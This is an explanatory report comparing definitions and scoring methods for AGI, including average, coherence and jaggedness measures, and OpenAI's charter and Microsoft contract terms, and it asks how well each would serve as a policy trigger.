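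Other people say "AGI" only to mean that AI will get much better. Toner suggests that they just say so, or use "superintelligence", a term that is also vague but refers to something still far enough away that the vagueness does little harm.

Because Toner's milestones are tied to consequences, they give some idea of what to prepare for, and a labor ministry and an AI lab would watch for different ones. But the milestones aren't ready to use as triggers, since people would still have to agree on a test for adaptability, and there is no accepted test for consciousness. Toner also likes vivid milestones, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. These make it clear what a forecaster expects, but anyone who waited for one before acting would act far too late.

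Todd tested the models of early 2026 against four prominent definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, and concluded that they met none. Google DeepMind's definition requires a system to match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Another compares AI with people on ten cognitive abilities, and one from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton requires AI to be as good as humans at nearly everything cognitive. Todd listed weaknesses such as managing projects that last more than a couple of days, learning from long experience and dealing with people trying to cheat the AI.

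Part of this is already out of date, since Todd's list also included finishing Pokémon, which models have now done. Todd takes OpenAI's definition to mean that an employer would prefer AI for almost any job, which is stricter than the charter's word "most".

Todd thinks saying AGI has already arrived makes it sound less important, because people will ask why so little has changed. Todd would rather talk about AI that can automate particular things, including coding, AI research, most remote work, science in general, and the production of chips and solar panels.

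### What a sequence of milestones assumes

Choosing a sequence of milestones requires a view about which abilities matter, whereas an all-tasks definition includes them all. The AI Futures Project's sequence makes sense if automated AI research leads quickly to everything else. Todd points out that anyone who expects progress to depend on revenue and computing power should choose other milestones, such as the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that a company could use for almost any remote job. If that view is right, years of fairly ordinary progress might follow a Superhuman AI Researcher, and strict controls at that point could be premature.

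A sequence of milestones can also leave out dangers that aren't on the way to the last one. None of the project's five milestones is about biology or cyberattacks. An AI that could coach someone through making a biological weapon might be unable to replace a company's programmers, so a government watching only for the Automated Coder could miss the danger.

The early milestones are also hard for outsiders to observe. A company is unlikely to lay off all its engineers to find out whether it has an Automated Coder, so someone has to judge what would happen if it did. The company's own staff are best placed to judge, but such insiders' estimates of uplift have been much higher than METR's measurements. If reaching a milestone brought restrictions, staff would also have a reason to report less uplift.

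If the theory behind the sequence is correct, there may be little time to act between milestones. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down before anyone builds a Superhuman AI Researcher, because they don't think companies are on track to make one that reliably shares human goals.

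## Scoring an uneven profile: averages, floors and spikes

Cotra's two bars don't combine AI's uneven results into a single answer. A trigger requires a yes or no, so someone has to decide how much a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Since October 2025, researchers have proposed averaging the scores, penalizing the low ones, and tracking the lowest level separately from the peaks. These methods can give very different answers for the same model.

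### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of statistics on test results. Most major intelligence tests follow the same classification. The paper's scoring system has ten domains worth 10% each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. It deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialist professional knowledge.

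| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

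Each domain's score is divided among smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is split into deduction (2%), induction (4%), working out what other people know (2%), planning (1%) and adapting to unstated rules (1%). The framework describes tasks but doesn't fix a set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals. Those differences are fine in a research measure, but a contract or law that used the score would have to name the grader.

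Although the score is an average, it is an all-tasks definition at its official bar, since a system can only average 100% by getting full marks everywhere. Averaging matters if somebody sets a lower pass mark. With ten equal domains and a pass mark of t%, the lowest score a system can have in one domain, as a share of full marks, is

100 − 10(100 − t),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. A pass mark of 95% therefore guarantees at least half marks in every domain, while a pass mark of 90% guarantees nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about exactly this case. A system could score 90% overall and 0% on memory storage, and its "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

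### Memory storage as the binding domain

In October 2025, GPT-5 fell short of full marks in eight of the ten domains, which left eight conditions unmet. Long-term memory storage was the only domain in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. The tests measure whether a system can recall an address from earlier in the day, say what it discussed with someone yesterday, or keep applying a formatting rule its user explained earlier in the week. Neither model learned from its conversations, because its weights stayed fixed after training.

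Memory storage is also the domain that Adam Khoja, one of the framework's creators, expects to be hardest. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the remaining gaps by the kind of progress they need. They think ordinary research and engineering can probably close the others, but that memory storage needs a breakthrough roughly as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that the latest models had increased his confidence in this forecast.

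The other gaps are less separate than they look in the table. GPT-5 lost six points in visual processing, three on visual working memory and two on induction. Khoja and Hiscott think it lost the induction points mainly because it had trouble seeing the puzzles. On one visual reasoning test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the problems as text. So about 11 of GPT-5's 43 missing points seem to involve vision, and better vision could raise scores in several domains at once. Memory storage accounts for another ten of the missing points.

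### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. For example, a programmer can compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting an entire codebase into its input and relying on its working memory. They expect this to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and it also takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention. Another contortion is letting a model search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that such workarounds make a model look more general than it is and lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive.

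This worry is reasonable for anyone studying intelligence, but it is less relevant to a trigger meant to prevent harm, because a workaround can cause the same damage as a genuine ability. An attacker's agent doesn't have to remember which passwords it has tried if it keeps a list. If the public models that reached METR's 27-hour time horizon would still score zero on memory storage, then they can do long tasks despite that weakness, though it might still prevent them from running an operation that lasts for months.

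### No score for a 2026 model

Nobody appears to have published an AGI score for a model from 2026. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly score higher than 57%, given its results on sheet music, computer screens and unfamiliar puzzles. But no model can exceed 90% without some long-term memory storage.

GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so further improvement there can't raise the total. The example problems in mathematics include finding the area of a rectangle inside a quarter circle. A model that can do such problems gets the same mathematics score as one that proves theorems mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. The cap makes sense for a comparison with a well-educated adult, but it means the score doesn't measure how far a system has gone beyond that adult, which may be what people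 most need to know.

### Making weak domains count for more

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets a system make up for having no memory by being good at mathematics. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. Fourati therefore wants general intelligence to mean adequate ability in every essential domain, and replaces the average with a generalized mean. If sᵢ is the score in domain i as a fraction of full marks, and n is the number of domains, the generalized mean is

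Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

A lower exponent p makes low scores count for more. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, so the formula becomes a weakest-link criterion. For a system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.3, the harmonic mean 0.18 and the minimum 0.1.

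Fourati considers the average too generous and the minimum too strict, since the minimum changes only when the worst domain improves. The final measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati calculated the GPT-5 score from an earlier version of its profile, which added up to 58%. The published profile, which adds up to 57%, gives about 23%.

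GPT-5's published profile, as fractions of full marks, is 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. At p = 0.5, the square roots add up to about 7.0. Dividing by ten and squaring gives 0.49, only 0.08 below the ordinary average. At p = 0 or below, the zero for memory storage would make the whole result zero, so Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth. At p = 0, the nine other scores multiply to about 0.0073, and including the millionth and taking the tenth root gives 0.15. At p = −1, the result is still practically zero.

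The choice of one millionth has a large effect. The results below are for GPT-5's published profile, with that replacement and with 1% of full marks instead.

| Type of mean | Zero replaced by one millionth | Zero replaced by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (average) | 57% | 57% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 50% |
| p = 0 (geometric) | 15% | 39% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 20% |
| p = −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 9% |
| **Average over the range** | **23%** | **36%** |

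No memory test could distinguish an ability of one millionth from one of 1%, yet choosing one over the other changes GPT-5's score by 13 points. Fourati also states the formula for scores from 0 to 100, but the published results match scores from 0 to 1. On the stated scale, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 10%, not the 16% that Fourati reports.

Splitting a domain into smaller parts can also change the result. GPT-5 scored 70% on on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one part of it, adapting to unstated rules, which is worth one point in a hundred on the whole test. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean inside the domain, that zero cuts the 70% to 19%. Auditory processing falls from 60% to about 1%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too generous. Another possible conclusion is that the score mostly depends on how many categories the test uses for the same weakness.

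Fourati supports the coherence scores by comparing them with results on other tests. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model got about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved isn't comparable to a percentage of human ability, and a puzzle test doesn't measure the missing memory that lowers GPT-5's coherence score.

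The measure is better at showing what might happen when a bottleneck is removed. Fourati simulates a future model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. On the published profile, this change raises the ordinary average from 57% to 60% and the coherence score from 23% to about 54%. If memory does hold the other abilities back, a jump of that size is the right result. But a government that planned to act at 50% could see the score rise from less than half that level to above it from one month to the next.

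### A floor with spikes above it

A third approach, from Google DeepMind researchers, starts from their 2023 scale, Levels of AGI, which ranks a system against people who have the relevant skills. As Todd explains, a "competent AGI" beats the 50th percentile of skilled people, an "expert AGI" beats the 90th, and a system at the top level beats everyone. The 2025 update placed current AI at "emerging", the level below "competent".

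In their January 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues treat the level of AGI as a floor and the spikes above it as something to track separately. A system's floor could be "emerging" even if it codes better than nearly all experts. This is the most useful of the three ideas for designing a trigger, because it doesn't require one number to represent both the floor and the spikes.

In the paper, AGI is a minimum level across all skills, but in another DeepMind paper, "competent AGI" means reaching the human median on *most* cognitive tasks. A system could meet the second definition while scoring below the median on some tasks, so the median is not a strict floor.

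To compare very different tasks on one scale, Morris and colleagues convert each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. They then cut off extreme values:

zᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores, and C is a limit such as 3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

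J = √[(1/N) Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ the average z-score. An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. A uniformly terrible system and a uniformly superhuman one both get zero.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the index with two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem mathematics competition on which people averaged 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

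| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME z-score | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap is 1.99 + 1.02 = 3.01, so the index is 1.50. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap is 2.29 − 0.47 = 1.82, so the index is 0.91. Morris and colleagues use the example to illustrate the method. It doesn't show that Gemini is becoming less uneven in general, because a third task on which the newer model did very badly could reverse the result.

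The tests also limit what the index can show. A perfect 15 on AIME gives a z-score of about 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics score had almost no room to rise, however good the model might be at harder problems. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives about 1.57. A model that got everything right on both tests would still have a jaggedness index of 0.47, because the human scores are spread differently. The human comparison groups also differ. Morris and colleagues treat AIME takers as experts, and Gemini's mathematics would look far more exceptional against ordinary adults.

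The cutoff is the bigger problem for a trigger. With C = 3, a system three standard deviations above people at finding software flaws gets the same capped z-score as one that is ten above. If a system's weaker abilities improve while its dangerous spike grows past the cutoff, the index falls. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human level such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile. That would make it easier to interpret but would still hide any growth beyond the limit, so a trigger also needs the uncapped results.

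### What spikes could do before the floor rises

Morris and colleagues expect uneven systems to transform society before AGI, mainly because a spike can match the needs of one sector. A system with a reasonably high floor could replace most of the labor in a line of work if its spikes covered the skills required. Or a sudden improvement in finding software flaws could let attackers into power grids or banks before anyone had strengthened the defenses.

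The floor still matters, because they expect a system that stays at "emerging" to have less effect. They leave open whether a "competent" floor with certain spikes could bring risks that people had previously expected only at higher levels. They also expect a rising floor to make dangerous spikes more likely. People who watch only the floor could be surprised by a spike, or, if they watch only the spikes, could miss the general improvement that lets a system use its strengths.

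All of this is argument, unsupported by measurements of real systems. But the first part fits AI's record in 2026 well. Models were finding new results in mathematics and writing most of a leading lab's code while their makers still treated AGI as something in the future.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI. They use "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already exceed people in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. Its best abilities would have been far above the human median for years by the time its weaker ones reached that level, so it is misleading to imagine it as an ordinary office worker in software form.

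A revised version of the report gives examples of what AI could already do. In one, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux and drafted repairs. The flaws could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. Finding such flaws helps attackers as well as defenders.

Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $4,000 in four years. So even if AI's strongest abilities stopped improving, many more people could afford to use them while its weakest abilities still fell short of the AGI threshold. The trend might not hold, and they note that attackers and defenders could respond to lower prices by using much more computing power.

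The report is less helpful on where exactly AGI begins. It borrows a universal intelligence score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer can represent, giving simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate that score for a real system, and Genewein and colleagues use it only to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with superintelligence well beyond AGI. A precise line doesn't matter much for that argument, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who had promised to act when AI crossed it.

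### A profile measured in percentiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March, sets out a more detailed plan for measuring the floor. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

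For each faculty, testers would give the same wide range of private tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education. They would then work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The framework doesn't combine these percentages into an overall score. Burnell and colleagues consider a result below the human median on even one faculty a significant weakness, and expect a system with such a result to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

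Most people would fail a test that required them to be above the human median on all ten faculties, because the result depends on a person's weakest faculty. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would pass, but in reality they are correlated. Suppose each person's score on faculty i is Xᵢ = (Zᵢ − Z₀)/√2, where Z₀ to Z₁₀ are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Any two faculties then have a correlation of 0.5. All ten scores are above the median only if Z₀ is the smallest of the 11 draws, which has a 1 in 11 chance. So about 9% of people would pass, and the other 91% would have at least one "significant weakness".

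This framework and the AGI score would treat some of the same abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also judge what a system achieves, whatever the method, and test it together with its built-in tools. An assistant that stores notes in a file and looks them up the next day might therefore get credit for memory under their framework but not in the AGI score. The drawback, they admit, is that the same model can seem more intelligent when somebody builds better software around it. GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example.

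Nobody could have used the framework as a trigger when it came out, because many of the tests didn't exist. *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the announcement on Google's blog (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists five faculties with especially large gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these faculties. Burnell and colleagues' example profiles are of imaginary systems.

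### What each score would do as a trigger

The methods are easiest to compare if a government promises to act at a score of 50%. The examples below are GPT-5, Fourati's variation on GPT-5 with some memory, and two invented systems. All figures use Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains.

| System | Average | Coherence score | Lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, memory storage at 0% | 90% | 38% | 0% |
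| All ten domains at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with memory storage at 30% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

All four systems meet a trigger based on the average score, only two meet a trigger based on the coherence score, and only the evenly mediocre system meets a trigger based on the lowest domain score. The system with nine perfect scores is probably the most dangerous of the four. It reasons, reads, writes and does mathematics as well as a highly proficient adult, and its user can keep notes to help with its poor memory. But both the coherence score and the lowest domain score rank it below a system that is worse at everything except memory.

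The average does better here, but it can trigger action too early. GPT-5 would have met the trigger in August 2025, even though the score doesn't show whether it could do anything that called for emergency controls. A company might also announce that its model had reached 90% of AGI when the model still couldn't learn a colleague's name. People who planned around that number would expect the automation of whole jobs too early.

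The three methods agree more as the pass mark rises, and completely at 100%, because any generalized mean reaches 100% only when every domain score does. Fourati therefore agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about what would count as reaching AGI, but disagrees with them about how far away it is.

Raising the exponent p instead of lowering it gives spikes more weight, and as p goes to infinity, the generalized mean approaches the highest score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so a trigger based on its highest score would have gone off at once, for abilities that aren't alarming in themselves. A pocket calculator would set off a similar trigger if arithmetic were on the list. The highest score is a useful trigger only if the list is limited to risk-relevant abilities and the scores can keep rising past the human level.

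The ten-domain lists don't include hacking or virology, so two systems with identical profiles could differ greatly at both. Morris and colleagues discuss profiles of practical skills as an alternative. These could include coding or cyberattack directly, but one European database lists about 14,000 professional skills, and any shorter selection would be open to dispute. They also consider profiles based on how people use AI, which would show real effects, but only after those effects had begun.

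Unlike any of the summary scores, a profile can show whether a system has a dangerous combination of abilities. A government could promise to act when a system finds software flaws better than most experts and plans at least as well as an ordinary adult. The planning requirement would prevent a false alarm over a narrow tool that could find flaws but do nothing with them. The system's hearing and social skills wouldn't matter. If a human attacker could do the planning, the government would have to drop that requirement.

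Hendrycks and colleagues keep the main dangers separate from their AGI score. They define a "Pandemic AI" that can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, a "Cyberwarfare AI" that can carry out complex attacks on systems such as energy grids, and a "Recursive AI" that can do all of AI research without human input. They note that these systems could arrive before or after AGI, and an AGI score of 57% or 90% doesn't show which will come first.

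## OpenAI's charter, its Microsoft contract and the "AGI era" announcement

OpenAI has made two commitments that depended on AGI. In 2018 it promised to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. In a contract that began in 2019, it agreed that Microsoft's rights to its technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies removed AGI from the contract in April 2026, and about four months later OpenAI's president suggested that AGI had arrived.

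### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

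This condition depends on a forecast, so OpenAI would have to start helping up to two years before AI could do the last required task, when AI might still be bad at a lot of paid work.

But forecasters disagree too much for the condition to settle when that is, and the charter doesn't specify whose forecast counts. Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters would probably say the leading company already meets the condition, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI around 2050.

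The promise also requires OpenAI to admit that a rival is both ahead and trustworthy, and then to give up its own lead product. OpenAI doesn't have to do either while it believes it is ahead.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have ever acted on the promise, though it cited the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post about its strategy. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarizes a commentator's argument that Anthropic is exactly the kind of project the charter describes and that OpenAI should now help it, but the two companies are still competing.

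It's unclear whether the promise still holds. On April 26, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company. They don't mention stepping aside for another project, as Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Instead, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That could be a stronger commitment than the old one, since it allows for a pause, but it has no condition that an outsider could check. The new document doesn't withdraw or mention the charter, which OpenAI left on its website.

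### A contract that ended at AGI

A lot of money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the public wording from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Over the next seven years, the companies changed both the test for AGI and what depended on it.

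| Date | What AGI would end | How the companies would know |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | no public test |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | the same rights | OpenAI's systems could earn about $100 billion in profit |
| October 28, 2025 | revenue payments to Microsoft, its exclusive rights, and its access to research methods | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it |
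| April 27, 2026 | nothing | fixed dates replace the test |

The word "most" in the charter's definition would let an uneven system qualify as AGI, but the charter doesn't define how to measure "most". Suppose AI outperforms people at all the work they do on computers, and this work makes up 40% of jobs but 60% of wages. The AI would qualify as AGI if the companies counted wages, but not if they counted jobs. If a contract didn't specify the method, each side would favor the one that paid it more.

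For years, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

The profit test looks like a response to that worry. The Information, which Willison quotes, reported that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

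Under this test it didn't matter what a system was good or bad at. A model that was excellent at programming and very bad at everything else could have met it, if enough customers paid for programming. Competition could have kept even a model that matched people at every task from meeting it, if rivals sold equally good models and pushed prices down. The test was a reasonable contract term, though people have laughed at it as a definition of intelligence. Investors care about being paid, and Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the investors in full.

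The test would have been useless as a warning of danger, since a model can find software flaws without earning anyone $100 billion. It was also somewhat ambiguous as a contract term. The reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have argued that a new model had this ability long before the money came in.

### The expert panel

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement, summarized in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The agreement also made the declaration less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if some of those models were AGI. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or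 at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

The earlier wording didn't settle how to treat uneven abilities. If OpenAI had presented a model that could prove theorems but often failed at office work, the panel would have had to decide how much such a model could fail and still count as AGI. The announcement gave no standard for this and no information about who would choose the experts. In February 2026 the companies said their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged but didn't reveal it.

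The panel could also act only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could reject a premature claim, but it couldn't do anything if OpenAI reached AGI and didn't declare it. That was a small risk in this contract, because OpenAI would save money by declaring AGI. It would be a much bigger risk in a safety law, where a declaration would bring restrictions.

### Why both companies chose dates

The panel arrangement lasted six months. Under the agreement of April 27, 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a nonexclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone.

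*The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) gives certainty and predictability as reasons for the change. Both companies had reason to want them. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Under the October terms, Microsoft could have lost this income whenever a few experts decided that a model was general enough. If the experts were strict, though, OpenAI might have had to keep paying for many years because its models were still bad at a few things.

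The payments have a fixed end date and a capped total, so neither company has to worry about what the experts think, but the payments also no longer depend on progress. If everyone agreed in 2027 that OpenAI had built AGI, OpenAI would still owe Microsoft money until the end of 2030 or until it reached the cap.

This is a good way to divide revenue, because both companies mainly need to know how much they will pay or receive. It would work badly for safety precautions. A government that promised to introduce AI controls in 2030 would know when they would start, but dangerous abilities could arrive in 2027.

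### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have required a court to decide whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk, an early donor, sued in March 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its original mission. In the complaint, he called GPT-4 "an A.G.I. algorithm" and argued that it therefore fell outside Microsoft's license, according to a post by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. He cited a paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who reported early signs of general intelligence in the model.

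This was a weak argument under most definitions of AGI. GPT-4 didn't outperform people at most paid work, and it later scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI scale. But Musk could still make the argument because the license depended on a term that the companies hadn't publicly defined in a testable way.

The court never answered the question. Musk moved the case to federal court a few months later (SiliconANGLE, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). By the end of the trial, the claims were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding and abetting, according to Local News Matters. None of these claims required a jury to decide whether a model was AGI.

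On May 18, 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) notes that the jurors didn't rule on the merits of the complaint. DW reports that the judge accepted their verdict and dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

Even if the jury had been asked about GPT-4, its answer would have come 26 months after the first complaint. By then GPT-4 was long out of date, and the companies had removed the AGI clause three weeks earlier.

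### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, predicted that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

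Franzen (2026) wrote in *Welcome to the AGI era* that OpenAI considered Astra the likely start of AGI, and quoted the charter's definition. But in its written launch announcement, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and doesn't claim that it is AGI.

A reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes this exchange from The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

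Altman had made similar remarks on a podcast shortly before the launch. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and said that declaring it would have no significance. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports Altman's remarks and some skeptical reactions to Brockman's.

By September, nothing in the contract depended on whether AGI had arrived, so Brockman, OpenAI's president, could say that it probably had without having to prove it. Under the October 2025 contract, he would have had to be more careful, because Microsoft's lawyers would have scrutinized his wording. A formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel, and if the panel had agreed, OpenAI's revenue payments would have ended.

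### The reactions

On September 6 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived." The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was right about this. Nvidia is also a major OpenAI partner and profits when people believe AI is advancing quickly, so Huang's opinion isn't independent evidence.

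Forrester, a research and consulting firm, defined AGI in August 2025 as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It now says that Astra meets the standard for "competent" AGI, the first of four stages.

Forrester was right to write down its criteria a year in advance, but its verdict is generous. It finds Astra barely over the threshold on two of the three abilities and calls the third, collaboration, "the thin leg". Astra also loses what it learns during a session when the session ends. Forrester's first stage requires a system to work effectively only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is an odd requirement for *general* intelligence.

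Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used the strictest standard. He told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh is very probably right, but a system fails this standard if it lacks even one such ability, so it could keep failing for decades while it transformed the economy.

Other researchers disagree about what AGI is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than a person has read. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, but faster. More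 test results for Astra wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the three judge AGI by different criteria.

### One puzzle test, two scores

Brockman's best evidence of generality was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that uses OpenAI's own features.

In the standard setup, Astra carries only the notes it has written from one move to the next. In the other setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each.

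| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's features, Astra gets nearly everything right even at the lowest effort setting. Without them, its score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort. Astra's main difficulty in the standard setup therefore seems to be keeping track of what it has worked out, and extra thinking only partly makes up for this. Getting the higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

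Both setups are defensible. People remember their earlier thoughts while playing these games, so it seems reasonable to let a model keep its own. But ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. In that setup, Astra still fails more than a third of the test.

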